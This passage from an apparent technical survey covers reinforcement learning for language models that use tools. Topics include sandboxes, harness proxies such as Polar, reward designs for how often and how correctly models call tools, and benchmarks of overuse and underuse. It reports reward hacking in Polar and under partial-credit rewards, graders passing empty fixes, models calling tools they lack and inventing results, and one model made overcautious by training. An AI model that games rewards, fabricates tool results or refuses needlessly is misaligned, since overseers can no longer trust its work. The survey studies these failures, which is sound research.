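Other groups obtained similar results with a Python interpreter. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on worked solutions that contained code, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. The model solved 67% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition after 400 training steps. A version that learned to reason without code reached 40% after 1,080 steps. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) omitted the worked solutions and started from base models that had been pre-trained on mathematics. Its 7-billion-weight model reached 43.3% on the same competition,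 14 points more than reinforcement learning achieved without the interpreter. ReTool's worked solutions therefore helped but were not essential, at least for a model already familiar with Python.

Singh, Magazine and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to several kinds of tool in *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (ARTIST). They used GRPO with masked tool outputs to train models to solve mathematics problems with Python and to call functions over several turns of conversation. The models improved by up to 22 percentage points over their starting versions.

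All four projects used tasks whose results a program can check. The same year, Moonshot AI trained an agent for more open-ended research. According to *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. Training raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot attributes almost all of the gain to reinforcement learning.

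### Live tools and simulated ones

Search-R1 trains the model to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. The same query always returns the same passages, so two attempts differ only in what the model did, and researchers can run unlimited searches without paying a search company. But the model gets no practice with advertisements, dead links or pages that have recently changed.

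Simulation replaces the tool with software, often another language model, that generates the tool's responses. This makes it easier to cover thousands of tools, including ones that would be dangerous to practise on, such as payment systems. However, the model may learn what satisfies the simulator instead of what works with the real tool. Moonshot's earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), learned from both real and synthetic environments. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot used a tool simulator to generate training data at scale and ran code in real sandboxes to check the results.

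Whether a model trains in a simulated environment or a real one often depends on how hard the real one is to copy. For office tasks such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket, Yu and colleagues had AI agents build small working environments, each with a script to check the result. Other agents then tested every task and repaired the faulty ones. For web browsing, they considered it impractical to imitate realistic websites together with their databases, so the model practised on real ones. No script could check the outcome there, so they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, which made the reward less certain.

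### Sandboxes by the million

A model that learns to program has to run commands, some of which will delete files or crash the machine. Each attempt therefore needs a sandbox, an isolated, disposable computer environment with the right files and software. GRPO compares the rewards of attempts in the same group, so those attempts must start from identical copies of the sandbox. Otherwise, differences in reward could reflect the starting conditions as well as the model's decisions.

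Training can now involve millions of sandboxes. Moonshot created 51,219,741 of them, from about 1.5 million different starting images, to train and evaluate *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion weights released in July. This count comes from *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of the model's technical report. Yan and colleagues report that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks of October for 122 training runs on programming tasks, or about 26,000 per run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) mentions demand for millions of simultaneous sandboxes.

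Most of these sandboxes spend most of their time idle, waiting for the model to produce its next action. The wait took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime in the Amazon runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, and can reach about 98% for Kimi K3. Moonshot's system saves and suspends a waiting sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resumes it in 49. A suspended sandbox uses no processor time or memory. The system can also fork a finished sandbox so that a grader can run tests on the copy without altering the original.

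Moonshot first tried containers, which are light to run but share the core of the host's operating system. Kimi K3's more aggressive behaviour caused crashes and deadlocks, so the company moved to small virtual machines, each with its own operating system. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with one virtual machine per attempt, restored from a snapshot. Amazon still uses containers for these runs, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the containers would not protect against a malicious workload on the same machine.

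Sandboxes are a small part of the cost of training. Yan and colleagues put Amazon's spending on them at 1.7–4.0% of what it spent on graphics processors in three of its four sets of runs. The time that the attempts take matters more. *VenusRL* (2026) puts it at more than 70% of total training time. Amazon and others therefore train asynchronously, updating the weights on finished groups while other attempts are still running.

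### Training through an existing harness

Early training systems generally required researchers to write the agent loop inside the training software, as *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains. That was manageable for a model with one search tool, but products such as Codex and Claude Code have elaborate harnesses with their own tools, sub-agents and methods of shortening the context. Some of these harnesses are also closed-source. Researchers who wanted to train a model for such a harness often built a simplified imitation of it. In the notation used earlier, they trained the model on inputs from one function $H$ and deployed it with another. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this mismatch the most neglected gap between academic work and industrial practice.

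Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, found a way around it that doesn't require changing the harness at all. Whatever else a harness does, it has to send requests to a model. Polar intercepts these with a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the model:

1. The harness sends a request in the format of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, as it would in normal use.
2. The proxy translates the request and forwards it to the model in training.
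3. The proxy records the exact tokens that the model produces, along with their probabilities.
4. The proxy translates the reply back into the format that the harness expects.

When the session ends, Polar scores the result and assembles the recorded requests into training data. This is hard because each request repeats the conversation so far, and a programming session can include hundreds of requests. Xu and colleagues first tried treating every request as a separate example and giving each one the reward for the whole session. They observed significant reward hacking, which they attribute to noisy credit assignment. Their preferred method chains a request to an earlier one if its prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. A sub-agent or a shortened context starts a new chain. Over three training steps, this method reduced the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5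 minutes to 35.2.

The recording has to be exact because a harness passes text but training works on tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. If the model wrote "population" as two tokens and the training software later re-encoded it as one, the update would change the probability of a token the model never produced. Polar and Rufus-Air both keep the original tokens for this reason.

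Xu and colleagues used Polar to train a model with 4 billion weights on 293 programming tasks, with a separate training run for each of four harnesses. With Codex, the model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, rose from 3.8% to 26.4%. With Qwen Code, which was made by the model's developer, the score rose only from 34.6% to 35.2%. Much of the gain with Codex therefore probably came from learning to work with an unfamiliar harness.

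OpenForgeRL combines the same kind of proxy with remote containers, one for each attempt, and extends the method to office tasks, browsers and desktop software. For the office tasks, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-weight model on 892 successful trajectories from a stronger model, then trained it with GRPO on 343 tasks. On a benchmark called ClawEval, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks the model solved in all three tries from 21.7% to 31.7%. The share it solved at least once in three tries rose only from 52.1% to 55.9%. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do, as one would expect from a method that needs some successes to build on. The model also became better at recovering from errors, but this remained the weakest ability that Yu and colleagues examined.

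### Timeouts, wrong grades and unstable training

With remote tools, a single attempt that hangs can hold up a whole batch. Limiting the number of turns is unreliable because harnesses define a turn differently and some, such as Codex, have no such setting. Yu and colleagues therefore gave each attempt a generous time limit. They also discarded every attempt that ended in a timeout, a network fault or a crash, because a reward of zero would have penalized the sensible steps that came before it. But when a model runs out of time because it wastes steps, discarding the attempt removes a penalty that would discourage this. Polar instead recovers the partial record of an attempt that times out and labels it as such.

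Once a set fraction of the attempts in a round had finished, Kimi K3's training system paused the rest, updated the weights and resumed the unfinished attempts in the next round. A long trajectory can therefore contain text from several versions of the model, in which case the ratio $\rho$ starts further from 1. Moonshot added a per-token correction to keep training stable.

Tool environments can also produce wrong rewards. Yan and colleagues tested 500 known-correct programming fixes and found that 15 passed or failed depending on conditions in the sandbox, usually whether it had internet access. In the census example, if the grader wrongly failed attempt 1, all four rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. If the grader wrongly passed one of four failed attempts, that attempt would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as a real success. Amazon now checks each task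 before training by confirming that the known fix passes and an empty one fails. The empty fix passed on two tasks, so a model could have received full reward for them without changing any code.

Even with correct rewards, training can break down. Jin and colleagues compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses the same clipping but trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. GRPO's final score was about one percentage point higher for three of the four models, but PPO's was eight points higher for the fourth, which had the best result overall.

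Harnesses also make training less stable. If a trajectory produces many training examples and the software gives each example equal weight, long or fragmented trajectories dominate the update. A trajectory in which the model spawned ten sub-agents to answer the census question could affect the update far more than one in which it searched twice and did the subtraction. *Agent Lightning v1.0* identifies this weighting as a flaw in several existing systems.

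## Learning when to call a tool

The outcome reward in the census example did not discourage the pointless search for the city's area. A developer who wants the model to avoid such calls must first decide which calls are worth making.

### When a call pays

Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model gets the task right if it makes a call, and $p_0$ the probability if it doesn't. If a correct result is worth $V$ and the call costs $c$ in fees and delay, the call pays when

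$$(p_1 - p_0)V > c$$

Suppose a correct answer is worth $V$ and a search carries a penalty of $0.05V$. The model remembers an old census fairly well, and searching raises its chance of a correct answer from 0.92 to 0.95. The expected gain is $0.03V$, less than the penalty, so the model should answer from memory. For a recent census, searching raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.85. The expected gain is $0.45V$, nine times the penalty, so the model should search.

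Models often call tools for very little gain. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The model solved 82.3% of them without tools and 83.2% with tools, averaging 2.5 calls per problem. On average, the calls were worthwhile only if the resources each one used were worth less than about 0.4% of the value of a correct answer.

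If the reward depends only on the outcome, the expected reward is $p_1$ with the call and $p_0$ without it. Training therefore favours any call that helps at all, including the search for the old census.

Because useless calls go unpunished, a model can also learn to call tools for irrelevant reasons. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems. They attached a meaningless label that looked like a web index entry to every factual question. When they put the same label on GSM8K problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only the answers would have seen little wrong. Attaching labels that suggested Python to the maths problems in training had no comparable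 effect. The model had barely improved at those problems, and Yang and colleagues suspect that a model learns such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well.

Outcome rewards can also reduce tool use. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use image tools, and the model's calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image. This may happen because a model that handles a tool badly at first has a low $p_1$, and training steers it away from the tool before it has had enough practice to raise $p_1$.

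Rewarding the model for using tools is a crude remedy. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a zoom tool. When a model with little prior experience of the tool was trained with the bonus, its calls corrected more errors but also introduced more.

### Subtracting a cost or scaling the reward

The obvious way to discourage wasteful calls is to subtract something from the reward for each one. Another is to multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor below 1 if the model used a tool. The table gives the expected reward with and without a search, taking $V$ as 1:

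| Reward | Old census: search / no search | Recent census: search / no search |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.40 |
| Subtract 0.05 per call | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.40 |
| Subtract 0.5 per call | 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.35 / 0.40 |
| Multiply a correct answer's reward by 0.5 | 0.475 / 0.92 | 0.425 / 0.40 |

Subtracting the correct penalty of 0.05 gives the right decision in both cases. Subtracting 0.5 teaches the model to stop searching for the recent census, even though a search more than doubles its chance of being right. Multiplying by 0.5 still favors that search, but only slightly.

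Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives a failed attempt −0.5 if the model searched and 0 if it didn't, so the model can raise its reward by failing without searching. Multiplying the reward by the penalty gives 0 in both cases.

But multiplication doesn't reproduce the threshold either, because it makes the decision depend on the ratio of the two probabilities instead of their difference. With a factor of 0.5, a call has to more than double the chance of success to increase the expected reward. A search that raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.95 gains the same $0.45V$ as the search for the recent census, but the expected reward would be 0.475 with the search and 0.50 without it, so the model would learn not to search.

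### The OTC reward

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC* (short for "optimal tool calls"), chose multiplication. They had tried adding the two rewards and found that the model scored higher by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Their reward is

$$R = r_{\text{tool}} \cdot r_{\text{correct}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or 0. Let $m$ be the number of calls in the attempt and $n$ the smallest number in any correct attempt at the same question so far. In the version for GRPO, the tool factor simplifies to

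$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases}\cos\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+s}\right) & \text{if } n = 0\\[2ex] \sin\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0\end{cases}$$

The constant $s$ controls how quickly the factor falls. Wang and colleagues set it to the maximum number of calls, which was 4 for search. If the model has ever answered the question correctly without searching, a correct answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. If the fewest searches it has used to answer correctly is one, a correct answer earns 1 with one search and 0.87 with two. The reward therefore penalises only calls beyond this minimum.

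With a factor of 0.87 for one search, this reward favors the right decision for both censuses. Searching earns 0.82 for the old census, compared with 0.92 for not searching, and 0.74 for the recent one, compared with 0.40. The factor reduces the reward for a correct answer by about 13% for the first unnecessary search. This reduction comes from a cosine and a limit on the number of calls, and is unrelated to the resources a search uses.

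Wang and colleagues trained the same base models as Search-R1, but with the OTC reward. On one set of factual questions, their model with 7 billion weights averaged 0.99 searches, compared with 3.28 for the Search-R1 model, and answered 44.4% correctly, compared with 44.9%. On questions that require combining several facts, it averaged 1.01 searches instead of 3.74, and its accuracy was 36.6% instead of 38.0%. When asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers, the Search-R1 model searched for each man and then for both together, while the model trained with the OTC reward answered correctly without searching.

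Accuracy fell further in some tests. In a preliminary experiment with Python, a small model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition dropped from 26.7% to 20.0% as its calls fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per problem. On Bamboogle, a set of 64 questions unlike those used in training, the 7-billion-weight model fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. These tests are small, but they are evidence against the argument that the reward preserves accuracy. That argument assumes the model can always find the right answer, so that the tool factor only affects which correct attempt it prefers, but a real model may have to answer fewer problems correctly in order to make fewer calls.

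Wang and colleagues also report "tool productivity," the number of correct answers per call, which remains a central measure in the later version of their work, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*. Tool productivity is a poor guide to whether making fewer calls was worth the loss in accuracy. In the Python experiment, it more than doubled while accuracy fell by a quarter.

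### Small penalties in group comparisons

GRPO scales rewards by their spread within each group, which makes it hard to apply exactly the right penalty for a call, the option that looks ideal in the table. If four attempts all succeed and one of them loses 0.05 for making a call, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.95. The attempt with the call gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. A penalty of 0.5 would have produced the same advantages.

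*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) identifies this as a source of unstable training, because it strongly discourages correct attempts over trivial differences in tool use. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out the opposite problem in groups that contain both successes and failures. The difference between right and wrong answers accounts for nearly all of the spread in rewards in these groups, so a small penalty hardly affects the advantages.

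Together, these effects can reverse the decision. Suppose a search raises the chance of success on a question from 0.90 to 0.99, a gain of $0.09V$ for a cost of $0.05V$. If two of four attempts search, all four will succeed 79% of the time, and in those groups training applies its full strength to discouraging searches. Groups in which an attempt fails because it didn't search are too rare to offset this, so the model learns to avoid searching even though the expected gain exceeds the cost.

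Both projects separate the two goals. Fang and Sun penalise calls only in correct attempts, and only on questions where more than a fifth of the attempts succeed. They also cap the penalty's effect on the advantage. On GSM8K, their 7-billion-parameter model made 0.02 Python calls per problem, compared with 0.83 under ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was 92.8% rather than 91.0%. On one harder set, its accuracy was lower than under GRPO, at 72.3% compared with 74.7%. With tools switched off, their model still led by 4.8 percentage points on a mathematics competition. This suggests that $p_0$ isn't fixed, since a model that practises without a tool gets better at working without it.

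Yan, Tong and colleagues calculate one advantage for accuracy across all attempts and another for economy in tool use across the correct attempts only, then add the two with a weight of 0.15 on economy. They trained a model that answers questions about images, and report that the rate of tool use fell from 98% under standard GRPO to 2%, while accuracy on a test of fine visual detail rose from 88.7% to 91.1%. The weight still has to be tuned, since accuracy was only 87.4% with a weight of 0.20, below the result with no pressure to economise.

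Other projects from 2026 estimate whether the model needs the tool and adjust the reward accordingly:

- *Beacon* (2026) gives a correct answer that used code full credit if no attempt in the group succeeded without it, and partial credit otherwise.
- *ToolVision* (2026) samples sixteen answers with tools disabled before reinforcement learning begins. It rewards successful tool use only on questions where tools clearly help, and doesn't penalise a direct answer.
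- *AdaVDR* (2026) gives more weight to evidence that the model can't recover without the call. The share of calls that were necessary rose from 54.6% to 76.2% on one video-research benchmark and from 53.2% to 74.5% on another.

Yang and colleagues used another language model as a judge and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it classified as unnecessary. The search rate on the labelled maths problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%. A call classified as necessary was not penalised, whereas a flat penalty of the same size would have suppressed the useful search for the recent census. The weakness is that the judge's classification depended on whether a competent model would need the tool. A small model may need a calculator for a sum that a competent one can do unaided.

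### Knowing what the model doesn't know

To apply the threshold, a model must estimate $p_0$ before it answers. Researchers call the line between what the model can and can't answer reliably its "knowledge boundary." A model that misjudges this boundary makes calls it didn't need (tool overuse) or gives wrong answers that a call would have prevented (tool underuse).

Qian and colleagues define the overuse rate as the share of all questions that a model can answer unaided but calls a tool for anyway. On GSM8K, this was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. They then fine-tuned the models on worked solutions that explained at each step why the model's own knowledge was enough or why it needed a tool, and the rates fell to 38% and 16%. Wang and colleagues object that supervised demonstrations like these impose one pattern on models with different abilities, whereas reinforcement learning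 scores each model's own attempts. *AutoTIR* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines correctness, format and a penalty for incorrect tool use.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured which questions each of four small models needed a tool to answer. Each model attempted every question ten times without tools, and they counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether it used it. Across the models, this choice disagreed with the measured need on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions.

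The models both overused and underused tools. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to use it when needed on 3.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 15.0% and 39.0%. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B underused tools more often than it overused them, so a general instruction to call tools less often would have helped it with arithmetic but hurt it on factual questions.

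These figures partly reflect a strict definition. A model with a 0.92 chance of answering correctly, as with the old census, will fail at least once in ten attempts 57% of the time. In those cases, Cheng and colleagues would count the search as necessary, even though its expected benefit is less than its cost of $0.05V$. Their test also measures only $p_0$, so it doesn't show whether the model can use the tool well enough for it to help.

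Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could often predict whether the model needed a tool, more reliably for arithmetic than for factual questions. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need for a tool, the activations indicated the need correctly. They call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. Still, the result suggests that some models already have the information to make better decisions, and that training could teach them to act on it.

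### Asking, declining and stopping

A model can also ask the user a question or admit that it can't do the task. To compare these options, the calculation needs a further term for the harm done by a wrong result. If a wrong result loses $L$, an action that succeeds with probability $p$ is worth

$$pV - (1-p)L - c$$

and declining is worth roughly zero. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather and the model has no weather tool, but could guess correctly 10% of the time. If a wrong forecast does as much harm as a right one does good, guessing is worth $0.1V - 0.9V = -0.8V$, and the model should decline. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else sets $L$ to zero. Guessing then earns 0.1 on average and declining earns nothing, so training favours the guess.

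*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests these choices with 3,652 questions. The model can call a tool, ask for a missing detail, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. Every question requires a tool, so answering directly is always wrong. Some mismatches between the available tool and the request are subtle, as when a model with access to a database of student records is asked for a student's grades.

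Most of the openly available models that Ross and colleagues tested often failed to say when they couldn't answer. When the prompt offered no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call 67% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so 21% of the time. In a smaller test that classified written replies, GPT-4o called a tool 26% of the time under the same condition. The researchers think this happens because the training data contains many examples of calling tools and few of asking questions or declining.

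Supervised training on such examples helped, but made one model too cautious. That model, with 4 billion weights, chose correctly 67.8% of the time after training, up from 47.8%, but its score on a separate test of making the right call fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Ross and colleagues got a better balance by training on pairs of better and worse replies. This cut an 8-billion-weight model's calls to absent tools from 19% to 1.2%, while its score for making the right call stayed about the same (62.2% before and 62.5% after).

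Asking the user a question takes their time, so it is worthwhile only when the missing detail matters. Qian and colleagues treat the user as one more tool and tested models on vague requests that lacked two to four details. GPT-4o asked too few questions, averaging 1.2 per request, and recovered 41% and 16% of the missing details in the benchmark's two categories. After Qian and colleagues trained it, the smaller Mistral-7B asked 3.6 questions per request and recovered 74% and 65%.

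A model decides when to stop by making the same decision again after every result. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) treats when to stop as part of efficient tool calling, alongside which tool to call. At each step, $p_0$ becomes the chance of success given everything already in the context. Once the model has both census figures from reliable pages, another search might raise its chance from 0.96 to 0.97, which isn't worth $0.05V$. Considering one call at a time can also make a model stop too early. The first population figure is almost useless without the second, so the first search is worthwhile only as part of a plan to make both. Models also stop too late. Qian and colleagues describe one that searched for the current richest person, found several names in the results, and sent the identical query again.

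### Calls to absent or unsuitable tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to call tools that it doesn't have. The execution layer can't run such a call, but the model may go on to invent the result.

They chose 296 tools and wrote two requests for each that a model couldn't answer from memory. In the first test, the user named the tool, but the prompt offered no tools. In the second, the prompt offered only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model then judged whether each reply had made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on tool-use tasks with GRPO:

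| Training | Errors with no tool offered | Errors with an irrelevant tool offered | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, then training to prefer honest replies | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also raised both error rates. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised them too, from 4.1% to 5.4% and from 36.2% to 56.8%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the errors are most closely associated with reasoning rather than reinforcement learning in general.

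There is strong evidence that this kind of training can greatly increase calls to tools the model doesn't have, but weaker evidence that reasoning is the cause. The model that wrote out its reasoning also learned much more from training, as its reward shows, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of becoming more practised at using tools. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt for reasoning models told them to think first and then "conduct function calling," which may have encouraged the calls. Qwen3-8B made few errors when it had no tools, even with reasoning switched on, so reasoning models don't always behave this way.

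Instructing the model not to use tools that weren't listed in the prompt barely helped, reducing the first error rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest replies helped much more but lowered its reward on tool-use tasks. Yin and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable with current methods. The 8-billion-parameter model in *When2Call* is a partial counterexample. It nearly stopped calling absent tools without getting worse at making the right calls, but it hadn't gone through the same reasoning training. The reward may be a more basic problem. If every training task comes with a suitable tool, declining to call one is never rewarded, so the model isn't trained to do it.

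### Where the cost should come from

Wang and colleagues measure cost by the number of calls, which they chose for simplicity. A count is reasonable when every call is a search, but it gives a web search and a bank transfer the same price. When a call can harm other people, the cost should include the expected harm:

$$c = e + qH$$

Here $e$ is the expense of the call, $q$ is the probability that it causes harm, and $H$ is the size of the harm. Suppose a command to delete old files has almost no expense and raises the chance of completing a task from 0.40 to 0.85. If it also has a 1% chance of destroying another team's data, at a loss of $50V$, the expected harm is $0.5V$. That exceeds the gain of $0.45V$, so the model shouldn't run the command, although it would if it considered only the expense.

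The harm a tool call could do to others has to be estimated by people who know what the call could do and who would bear the damage. The model can't learn this by trial and error, because it practises in disposable sandboxes where deleting the wrong files hurts nobody. The harm doesn't show up in the deployer's bills either, because the loss falls on someone else. To make the estimate, people might use records of past incidents, the price of insuring against the loss, or legal limits on the risks that a company may impose on others. The developer can then write the result into the reward or the model's instructions. If the harm would be severe or irreversible, an average is a poor guide, and it is better to put the call behind a permission gate.

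Even for ordinary expenses, whether a call is worth making depends on the deployer. If a search costs one cent and raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.92 to 0.95, it is worth making if a correct answer is worth more than about 33 cents. A pharmacy checking a dose should make that search, and a free quiz app probably shouldn't. The deployer's choice of search engine also changes $p_1$. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that users may reasonably disagree about how much delay a more accurate answer is worth on tasks such as arithmetic, and they left such tasks out of their benchmark.

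The rewards in *OTC*, *AdaTIR* and *Act Wisely* all fix the trade-off between accuracy and tool use during training, so everyone who deploys the finished model gets the same one. A developer could instead state a penalty for calling each tool in the prompt, vary it during training, and reward the model according to the stated penalty. If the model learned to respond to the penalty, a deployer with a slow or expensive search engine could raise it without retraining the model.

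## Learning how to call tools and direct other models

A model that correctly decides to call a tool can still pick the wrong one, enter the wrong inputs, make its calls in the wrong order or misread the results. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish between these failures. Many researchers therefore score the calls themselves, but they disagree about how much credit a nearly correct call deserves.

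### Four ways to score one wrong input

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund the blue mug from her last order. The correct solution has three calls:

1. `find_customer` takes her email address and returns her customer number.
2. `get_order` takes the customer number and returns an order number, along with the item numbers of a blue mug and a green mug.
3. `refund` takes the order number and an item number.

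The model makes the first two calls correctly, then enters the green mug's item number in the third, and the refund goes through. The table compares how four rewards would score this attempt, a correct one, and one that stops after the second call:

| Reward | Refunds the blue mug | Refunds the green mug | Stops before the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (third call only) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit (third call only) | 4 | 2.5 | −3 |
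| Dependency graph (whole attempt) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Rubric with three items (whole attempt) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Zhang, Dong and colleagues, in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, used the exact match. The model scores 1 if it follows the required format and its call has the same tool name and the same inputs, in any order, as a reference call, and 0 otherwise. They also split each multi-step task into exercises that each supply the correct earlier steps and ask for the next call. The mug refund would become three exercises with scores of 1, 1 and 0, so the mistake would count only against the call that contained it.

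This method takes little compute because the tools never have to run. As *SpaceTools* (2025) explains, the training software only compares each call with the reference. But a different call that would have worked just as well scores 0. The model also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the earlier steps in each exercise are always correct.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit. When the reference contains one call, the model earns up to 1 point for the tool's name, up to 1 for the names of the inputs, and 1 for each correct value. If it earns $M$ points out of a possible $S$, the reward is

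$$R = F + 6\cdot\frac{M}{S} - 3$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The refund call has $S = 4$, and refunding the green mug earns 3 of the 4 points, so the reward is $1 + 4.5 - 3 = 2.5$.

Partial credit can reinforce a harmful mistake. Suppose that in a group of four attempts at the third call, one correctly refunds the blue mug, one wrongly refunds the green mug, and two call an unrelated tool. With exact match, the correct refund gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. With partial credit, the advantages are +1.26 for the blue mug, +0.70 for the green mug and −0.98 for each unrelated call, so training makes refunding the green mug more likely. But if no attempt in the group is correct, the model learns nothing from exact match, while partial credit still moves it towards the right tool.

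### Conflicting evidence on partial credit

Both projects tested their rewards on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls, and reached opposite conclusions about partial credit. Zhang and colleagues' model with 7 billion weights scored 84.8% when trained with a reward for exact matches only, and 82.6% when they gave 0.2 for the correct format and another 0.2 for the correct tool name. They attribute the difference to reward hacking, in which the model collects the easy points without getting the whole call right. Qian and colleagues' model with 1.5 billion weights scored 46.2% with their most detailed partial credit and 36.7% when a call had to match completely. For a 3-billion-weight model from the same family, the scores were 53.0% and 51.4%.

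The results conflict less than they appear to, because neither group tested the other's preferred reward. Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit only for the easy parts of a call, not for getting more of the inputs right. Qian and colleagues gave separate credit for format even in their strictest reward. The starting models also differed, and a very small model probably gains more from partial credit because it rarely writes a perfect call at first.

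Much of the smallest model's drop in score under the strict reward also came from failing to recognise when the tools on offer were irrelevant, rather than from writing calls incorrectly. It recognised irrelevant tools 56.4% of the time with detailed credit, but only 12.2% with the strict reward. On one set of synthetic questions that tested whether it could write correct calls, it scored nearly the same with both, at 78.0% and 76.4%.

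A developer could start with partial credit and tighten the standard as the model improves. *MATCH* (2026) describes a project called Tool-Zero that does this. Qian and colleagues similarly tried shifting the reward's weight from format to correctness. A gradual shift helped two of their three models slightly, while an abrupt one hurt all three.

### Rewarding the order of dependent calls

*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model attempt the whole task, then scores its calls against a dependency graph, which records which calls need results from which others. In the mug example, the graph links `find_customer` to `get_order` and `get_order` to `refund`.

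Half of the reward, $R_{\text{atomic}}$, is the average score of the model's calls. Each call's score is the mean of two numbers. The first includes a third of a point each for getting the tool's name right, the names and types of the inputs right, and every value right. The second is 1 if the call runs without an error. The green mug's refund scores $(2/3 + 1)/2 = 0.83$, so the average over the three calls is 0.94.

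The other half is the share of required steps that the model took after the steps they depend on:

$$R_{\text{orch}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of required steps. $d_i$ is 1 if the model called the tool for step $i$ after calling the tools for every step that $i$ depends on, and 0 otherwise. Only the tool's name has to be correct, so a model that refunds the green mug scores 1 on this half and 0.97 overall. A model that stops after two correct calls scores 1 on the first half and 2/3 on the second, or 0.83 overall.

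This ranking is reasonable for the travel searches on which Cheng and colleagues trained their models, because their environment replays saved responses from Booking.com and a wrong call changes nothing. For refunds, the ranking should be reversed, since stopping does less harm than refunding the wrong item. A designer who reuses the reward for tools that move money would need to subtract the expected harm from it, like the penalty for a call in the previous section.

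In a test that used the same 100 queries for training and evaluation, Qwen3-8B improved only when trained with both halves of the reward. It completed 37.5% of the required turns before training and 52.1% after training with both halves, compared with 32.2% after training with $R_{\text{atomic}}$ alone and 37.5% with $R_{\text{orch}}$ alone. The mug example suggests why, since $R_{\text{atomic}}$ gives a model that makes one correct call and stops the same score as one that finishes the task, and $R_{\text{orch}}$ gives the same score whether the item number is right or wrong.

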